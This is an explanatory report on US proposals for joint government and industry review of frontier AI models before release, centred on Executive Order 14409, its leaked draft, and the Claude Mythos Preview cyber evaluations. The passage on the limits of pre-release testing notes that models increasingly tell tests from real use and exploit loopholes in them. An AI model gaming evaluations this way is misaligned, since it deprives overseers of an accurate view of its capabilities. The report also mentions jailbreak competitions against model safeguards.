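# Joint government and industry evaluation of new AI models before release: the US proposals and their legal authority

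## Background: testing AI models before release

In a joint evaluation, a government and AI companies share the work of reviewing a new AI model before the public or business customers can use it. They may share the design of the review, the testing, or the choice of who gets early access. The main US arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, companies may voluntarily give federal agencies early access to their most capable models. The order marked a change of course for Trump, who had begun his term in January 2025 by repealing his predecessor's order on AI safety.

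### Frontier models and what the tests measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text or images. A program that only reads X-rays would not qualify. Last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today, so people writing rules need a fixed threshold. In 2023, US officials used the amount of computing power that goes into training a model, which a company can estimate before it starts. But developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds based on training. In 2026, officials chose measured capability instead, so somebody has to test a model before anyone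 knows whether the rule applies to it.

A pre-release evaluation covers the model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of the company's safeguards. For capabilities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the usual list: hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and acting without human control. The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. A common benchmark for hacking is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a more ambitious test, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A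 model must complete 32 steps in sequence, starting with reconnaissance, to take over the network. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Other tests involve people, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Red teams, groups who play the attacker, test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around them. They usually find many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a large 2025 competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Testers therefore want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, as well as what an ordinary customer would see.

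Before releasing a model, a company can still easily add protections, limit access to a few customers, or wait. Several companies added protections in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Once other firms have built products on a released model, fixing it disrupts their operations. Bengio and colleagues add that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that remedies at that stage have limited effect. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), it cannot recall the copies other people have made.

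The drawback of testing before release is that testers know less than they would afterwards. They work in artificial settings, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Current tests are not good enough to rule out any given harmful capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, for example, testers learn only that they could not get it to succeed with the time and computing power they had, whereas a successful break-in shows that the model has the capability. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that does not.

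### Executive orders and statutes

The legal instrument behind a demand determines how much the government can require of a company at this stage. A statute, which is a law passed by Congress, can bind companies directly and set penalties, and a president cannot repeal it alone. An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Executive Orders*, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. An order has legal force only where the president already has the necessary power, either from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the presidency, or from Congress. Most orders tell federal officials how to use powers they already have. A later president can generally revoke an order.

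An executive order can still impose requirements on companies if a suitable statute authorizes them. In Executive Order 14110 (E.O. 14110) of October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI companies, citing the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence. Trump's E.O. 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It also bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company that never submits a model does not violate the order. Whether Congress should require such tests was still an open question in July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*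 (2026) set out the options for legislators.

### The 2023 order and what survived it

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company had added safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using its dangerous abilities.

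The Commerce Department was to require companies building such models to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and how the models did in red-team tests. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. These reporting requirements gave no official the power to delay a release, and until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no tests on those subjects had no results to report.

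Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the reporting duty covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the general threshold for models in about eleven and a half days. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, as the law firm Steptoe described in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

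Trump revoked E.O. 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 revocations. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios quoted those words in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* when the policy later changed.

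On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which sat inside NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and gave the new centre the job of resisting "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. But in the same statement he put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and told it to seek voluntary agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service sees in this period an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.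 The government entered 2026 with a team that could test models, but without the 2023 order that had obliged companies to report their own results.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Its reason, given in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million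 times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. It wanted better safeguards before offering models of this class widely. Anthropic was also discussing the model's capabilities with US officials, but the company itself decided to hold the model back and chose who received it.

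Tests by the AI Security Institute supported the claim that Mythos Preview was an advance. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get through a well-defended system.

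Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gave an outside estimate of the size of the jump. The research group combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

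It is harder to tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

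Testers who get a model early may be testing a weaker version than the one customers eventually use. Some of the published scores for Mythos Preview came from an early version that was roughly level with GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The UK institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but according to Epoch AI, the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

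Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI, disputes that there was a jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, he argued that the new models were on a trend that had been visible for years (Meserole, 2026). His evidence included an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would be 87% in early 2026. Mythos Preview reached 93%. Epoch AI's index is more relevant to hacking ability than this test is. The two accounts also differ less than they seem to, because if Mythos Preview was seven months early, the trend alone would have produced a similar model around November 2026. Officials would then have faced the same problem with more time to prepare.

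The administration moved within weeks. Axios reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, and that Mythos had been the first model to cause panic. Sources at the leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) also traced an earlier proposed order, which Trump had backed away from, partly to Mythos. These are press accounts of motive, and Trump's order, E.O. 14409, does not mention Mythos, but its scope is consistent with them. Its threshold for a "covered frontier model" depends only on cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

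## The May 2026 proposals for a working group and a government review

On 4 May 2026, about four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and government officials. The group would examine possible procedures for reviewing new AI models, including a formal government review. The Times cited unnamed US officials and people with knowledge of the discussions, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). A White House official would neither confirm nor deny the report and called talk of possible orders "speculation", as quoted in Arab News' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports*.

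Officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before. Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* reproduces Times passages in which people briefed on the talks said that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not to block their release. The review might resemble one Britain was developing, in which several government bodies check that models meet safety standards. heise's *Rethinking at the White House* lists the agencies that might lead it, which are the White House's cyber office, the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The working group would have to decide which agencies took part. The role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was still undecided.

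The Times's sources said the White House wanted to avoid political damage from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. Officials were also considering whether new models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. An agency that hopes to use a model's hacking abilities has reason to want early access to the model, even if nobody intends to delay its release.

Two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, went much further. He said on the record that new models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Such a system would let the government keep a model off the market, whereas under first access alone a company could release its model on schedule whatever officials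 found. The administration soon distanced itself from a required review (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, 2026).

### What companies and officials would share

People called several of these plans joint or collaborative, which can mean that companies and officials share any of three different jobs. They can write the review rules together, agreeing on what to test for, how long a review lasts and what follows from the result. They can test models together, with company and government staff working on the same model and comparing what they find. Or they can jointly choose which banks, hospitals or software makers get a model early, so that those organizations have time to fix their own weaknesses before everyone else gets it.

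These jobs give a company different amounts of influence. A company that helps write the rules affects the reviews of its competitors' models as well as its own, while one that only helps test its own model affects just that review, although its staff may steer the testers towards some risks and away from others. A say in choosing the early users is worth money, because those organisations are also customers.

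The working group was a plan for government and industry to write the rules together. AFP did not report any role for companies in the testing or mention early users. On 6 May, Hassett discussed what a model would have to go through but did not say who would design the process.

### The draft order of 21 May

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies on a planned executive order on 19 May, people familiar with the matter told The Information. OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI attended, along with cloud providers, chip firms, cybersecurity companies and banks. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but did not. The next day Politico published a leaked seven-page draft, which Cai (2026) described in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text. The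 order Trump signed in June matches the draft almost word for word, so the leak was very probably genuine.

Instead of a working group, the draft would have given the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for submitting models. The process would include a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". Companies could submit such models through the framework, which would be designed "with AI developers". Companies would therefore help write the terms of access, but the government would set the threshold and share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

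Early press accounts differed on the review period. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies would share their models at least 90 days before public release, while The Information's sources said up to 90 days. The draft's wording was "up to 90 days", with no minimum, so a company could have shared its model only a week before release. According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, industry insiders pushed for a window of about two weeks.

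Many accounts also measured the 90 days to the wrong date. In the draft, the period ended when the company planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early use. If a company gave the government the full 90 days and its partners another 30, the public would get the model 120 days after the government did.

The draft offered little joint testing and may have reduced it. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes an anonymous former federal official who had seen the text. The official said that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations, explaining what they expected a model to do, but that the government now felt ready to take the model and work on it by itself. This is one person's understanding, based on conversations with the administration, and the draft did not describe how the tests would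 work.

Officials and developers would, however, "collaborate" on selecting the trusted partners. Anthropic had chosen the recipients of Mythos Preview on its own in April, so a company in its position would have been sharing a decision it already controlled.

| Proposal | Writing the rules | Testing models | Choosing early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, reported 4 May | Executives and officials together | A government review, as one option | Not mentioned |
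| Hassett's remarks, 6 May | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Draft order, 21 May | Framework designed together; threshold set by the government | By the government, on models that companies submit voluntarily | Developers and officials together |
| Signed order, 2 June | As in the draft | As in the draft | As in the draft |

### Why Trump cancelled the signing

Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," but did not say which. He also said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Most of the more specific explanations come from anonymous sources.

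Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump spoke between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until March and still advised him. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks "hated" the order too. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios's questions. Gizmodo, relaying Politico's reporting, gave another explanation, that some of the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

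Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. A senior White House official confirmed the last concern to Politico. The draft contained the same clause on mandatory licensing as E.O. 14409, but the clause could not stop a later president from issuing a different order, or Congress from passing a statute. Making the review compulsory would be easier once agencies had a working test and staff to run it. The voluntary testing that Sacks reportedly offered as a reason not to sign could make it easier in the same way.

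A technology industry source told Axios they did not see why the Treasury should lead this work, since CISA and NIST usually take the lead on serious software vulnerabilities. The source also said it was unclear whether a company that had lent a model to the US government for up to 90 days could share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

The industry was divided over the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to him, asking him to sign the order and calling for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Bannon and the activist Amy Kremer wanted a mandatory version, according to The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*.

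### How the order came back, and what changed

The order's supporters inside the administration were White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports, citing sources, that these three revived it over Sacks's initial resistance. Executives at several of the largest AI firms helped by telling officials that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Bessent also hoped to explore a similar cross-border framework in talks with China, which had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy.

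Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved a 30-day version that night. Aides drafted the final language on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it that day without a ceremony.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions nearly identical. A comparison of the leaked draft with the official text in the Federal Register bears this out:

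| Provision | Draft of 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in the consultations | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Official who decides which models count as covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | Same |
| Selection of trusted partners | Developers and government together | Same |
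| Mandatory licensing or preclearance | Section gives no authority for it | Same wording |
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury leads | Same |
| Expanded hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Within 60 days | Same |
| Prosecution of AI-enabled hacking | A priority for the attorney general | Same |

The hiring provision was already in the draft, although The Washington Times (2026) described it as new. The remaining differences are small wording changes, such as "Federal Government" instead of "U.S. Government".

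The text therefore helps in judging the explanations for the cancellation. WIRED's sources said that Sacks and AI companies had warned that 90 days was too burdensome, and the shorter review is the only change that clearly helped the companies. The Treasury kept its leading role. Neither version mentions tests by allied governments, although a shorter review would also shorten any wait. These differences don't prove why Trump backed out on 21 May, but they show that he was willing to sign after only small changes.

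Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and a limit to advanced models. According to a source, he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, had also pushed for the clause on mandatory licensing. All of these provisions except the 30-day window were already in the draft of 21 May. If the account is right, Sacks and Baasch had secured most of what they wanted before the cancelled ceremony, but Sacks still objected to the order. Baasch was also resisting something close to the approval process that Hassett, his boss, had publicly described on 6 May.

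On the day of the signing, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

### What the proposals left undecided

The accounts of 4 May did not name any prospective members of the working group. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it was unclear whether those companies, smaller developers or outside researchers would get seats. It was also unclear whether executives would vote on the review procedures or only advise. With a vote, the three companies could have helped set conditions for the release of a rival's model.

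The draft dropped the group but still called for a framework designed "with AI developers". It did not specify which developers, or who would decide if they and the agencies disagreed. It left the same questions open about the choice of trusted partners, and so did the signed order. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Associated Press that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

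The draft also contained no rule on who would own the test results, whether a company could publish them, or whether one agency could pass them to another. It did call for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections when companies gave the government access to a model.

The test in the draft order measured how good a model was at hacking. A high score would make it a covered model and could lead to early government access, but the draft set no standard that a model had to pass before release. If testers found that a model's safeguards were weak, the order would not require the company to strengthen them or postpone the release.

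Some of the cooperation the working group might have provided came later by other routes. In July the administration set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Cairncross did not specify which developers had joined. On 4 August several major companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met officials in Washington to review the current draft of the voluntary framework, which the White House had no plans to publish (Forlini, 2026). On 29 September Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,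 Basu (2026) used the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the accord's terms.

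## How Executive Order 14409 selects and reviews a model

Section 3 of E.O. 14409 sets out the review arrangement in less than a page of the Federal Register. Subsection (a) directs agencies to build a test of hacking ability and set a threshold. Subsection (b) directs them to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, and subsection (c) limits how officials may interpret the other two. Most of the detail is in the test, which is classified, and in the framework, which the White House decided not to publish.

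### The benchmark and the threshold

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August 2026 to build the benchmark and design the framework. The benchmark must measure "advanced cyber capabilities", but the order sets no threshold for computing power, list of tests or minimum score that would make a model a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress in July that the order does not define the term.

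The benchmark is classified. If companies could see its tasks, they could train their models on them, even by accident, and a high score would mean less. But classification also keeps a company from checking in advance whether its own model will qualify. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the same goes for the threshold. Companies wanted to know whether their models would qualify while they were still developing them.

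The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Those words follow a sentence about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold, and the order names nobody to decide whether a given model is over it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both assume that the director also decides on individual models. That reading is more practical, since somebody has to make those decisions. The federation objects that one official then both sets the standard and judges which models meet it.

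Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the director of CISA, plus other Defense Department representatives "as appropriate". The director does not need these officials' agreement. Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department is on the list, although the Treasury comes first among the departments that build the benchmark. So CAISI, the testing centre inside Commerce, has no guaranteed say in whether a model is covered.

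### What a company can choose to do

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners. All of this is optional, even after the government designates a model as covered, so the developer could still refuse to give access to it.

The order has no rule on how officials get access to a model to test whether it is covered. The 30 days of access apply to covered frontier models, so the designation must come first, but officials cannot score a model they cannot use. The order also has no deadline for the test result, so a cooperative company could wait longer for the designation than it then spends in the review.

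The order requires "access" to the model. Agencies could use the model through a service that the company controls, without receiving a copy of its weights, or run it inside a government system, where the government would be responsible for any theft. Either way, access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk, which is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. The order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework.

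The limits on use may matter most to a company that deals with the NSA. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August, according to Defense One. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. So the NSA could want to use a submitted model as well as test it. Whether it may keep using the model after the review, or use it against a foreign network during the review, depends on terms that are not public.

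If an agency broke those terms, the company could not sue under the order, because Section 5 states that the order creates no enforceable rights. The company would need to sue under a contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials may ask participating companies probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results, and that hackers could target the federal systems that hold the answers.

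### Thirty days before "other trusted partners"

Government access under the order lasts up to 30 days and, as in the draft, ends when the company plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. Much of the press mistakenly counted the 30 days back from public release, as it had with the draft's 90. Breaking Defense (2026) described agencies and trusted partners getting early access together "for 30 days prior to publication", and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) made the same mistake.

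As the order is worded, the NSA gets the model first, then a bank, then the public. The bank needs a head start on the public to find and fix its own weaknesses, but that head start begins only when the government's turn ends, and the order sets no minimum length for it. As the press reads the order, the NSA and the bank could start work on the same day, a month before the public.

The order sets no maximum either, so a company cannot tell from it how long a full review would delay a launch. As a rough guide, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later. If the government had first had sole access for the full 30 days, the public would have waited 43 days from the start of government access.

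The government's period ends when developers "plan" to release the model to partners, so the company chooses the end date. The order does not cover a company that plans to release its model directly to the public and so has no partner release date.

The unpublished framework may count the days differently from the order. People briefed on it told Axios about a 30-day "pre-release" review but didn't specify which release they meant. If they meant the public release, press accounts of the timing would be correct about the practice, even though they misstate the order.

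### Choosing the trusted partners

Developers may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", with the stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order comes closest to listing candidates. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are much smaller than most of the organisations Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to in April.

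There are no criteria for choosing among them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The order also leaves open who makes the final decision on the list of partners. GPT-5.6 was an early trial of the arrangement, after Trump had signed the order but before the framework existed. A source told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small set of "government-approved partners" (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's own announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted by the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has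 Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Officials approve the list in the Axios account, but they may only receive it in OpenAI's. Either could count as collaboration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term.

### The clause on licensing

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing requirement, so an official could not cite Section 3 as the legal basis for telling a company to wait for permission.

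The clause may not have taken any power away from the administration. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licence this way, because the order does not invoke a statute that would allow one and Congress has not passed a new law. The clause also covers only "this section". Section 5 preserves the powers other laws give agencies, and on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models.

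The White House relied on the clause a month later. When a source told Axios that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light" for wide release, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. In June, another source had told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the same model. Both accounts can be true, because a company may not legally need approval but still prefer not to launch without it, especially just after a competitor has lost access to its market.

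### What is known of the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On the morning of 4 August, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that even the three companies had not seen the details of the finished version.

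Officials went through it at the White House that day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, but that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The text may not have been final. The White House called it complete, but Forlini's sources had reviewed a "current draft".

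The companies also learned that the White House would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. What the public knows of the contents therefore comes from anonymous people who attended the briefings. Their main account, in Axios, has these points:

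- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. There is no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of "national security risk".
- Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and no single office runs it.
- The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials want a version as close to public release as possible, not an early one.

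The first point does not match the order, which bases the threshold on hacking ability alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon poses a national security risk even if it is poor at hacking. The framework may have widened the definition, or the sources may have summarised the classified threshold loosely.

Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. This could mean the developer's own staff, as Nolan reads it, but it could equally mean government employees, since the phrase comes just before the points about secure storage and access logs. If Nolan is right, the limit would disrupt AI companies' work, because they use their new models internally before release. It would also go beyond the order, which deals with release to others and doesn't restrict internal use.

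Little more became public in the following months. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event for the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the complete text under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026), and it sued on 1 September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. The accord of 29 September is a different document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

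The only confirmed review of a named model since the framework's completion is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Altman told Axios for *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra before its release. The process was voluntary, he said, "but we of course did it". OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A threshold for hacking ability that excluded such a model would be hard to explain. Neither Altman's published remarks nor the overview covers whether the NSA director designated Astra, how long the government had it, or which partners got it early.

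OpenAI released Astra exactly 30 days after the company briefing on 4 August. If it gave the government access only after that briefing, there was not enough time for a full 30-day review followed by a separate period for trusted partners. Either the review was shorter, the partners had no separate period, or OpenAI gave officials access before they had explained the framework to the company.

### Whether open-weight models are excluded

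The order can apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although the framework appears to exclude them, as reported. Section 3 refers to "AI models" without qualification, and its clause on licensing mentions the "publication" of models, which would naturally include posting weights online. An open-weight model that scored above the threshold would therefore meet the order's description of a covered frontier model.

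The framework excludes open-weight models because its reported definition covers only closed-source models. Defense One also reports that the White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework also states that it does not restrict open models once a company has released them. The exclusion is not in the order, so agencies could drop it by revising the framework, without Trump having to sign anything.

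Nolan points out that the exclusion applies to the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This probably changes little in practice, because those companies were unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA before launch, and American officials can download the weights and test them after launch.

American developers of open-weight models are more affected, and they disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Some people see an advantage for companies trying to catch up, which would face fewer hurdles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights are not sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exclusion is odd on security grounds, because a company cannot recall published weights, which makes testing before release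 more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

### A review, day by day

Suppose a company has nearly finished a closed model that is very good at hacking. The company wants to take part in the review and launch the model about six weeks after Day 0, the day the government gets access.

| Day | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | The company asks whether the model is covered | The option to ask, with no deadline for an answer |
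| −5 | The NSA director decides that it is | A duty to consult other officials; assessments shared "as appropriate" |
| 0 | The company gives the government access | Up to 30 days, under protections that the framework specifies |
| 15 | Company and officials settle on 20 early users | Joint selection, with no criteria |
| 30 | The early users get the model | The end of the government's period |
| 45 | The company releases the model to the public | No rule on how long the early users' period lasts |

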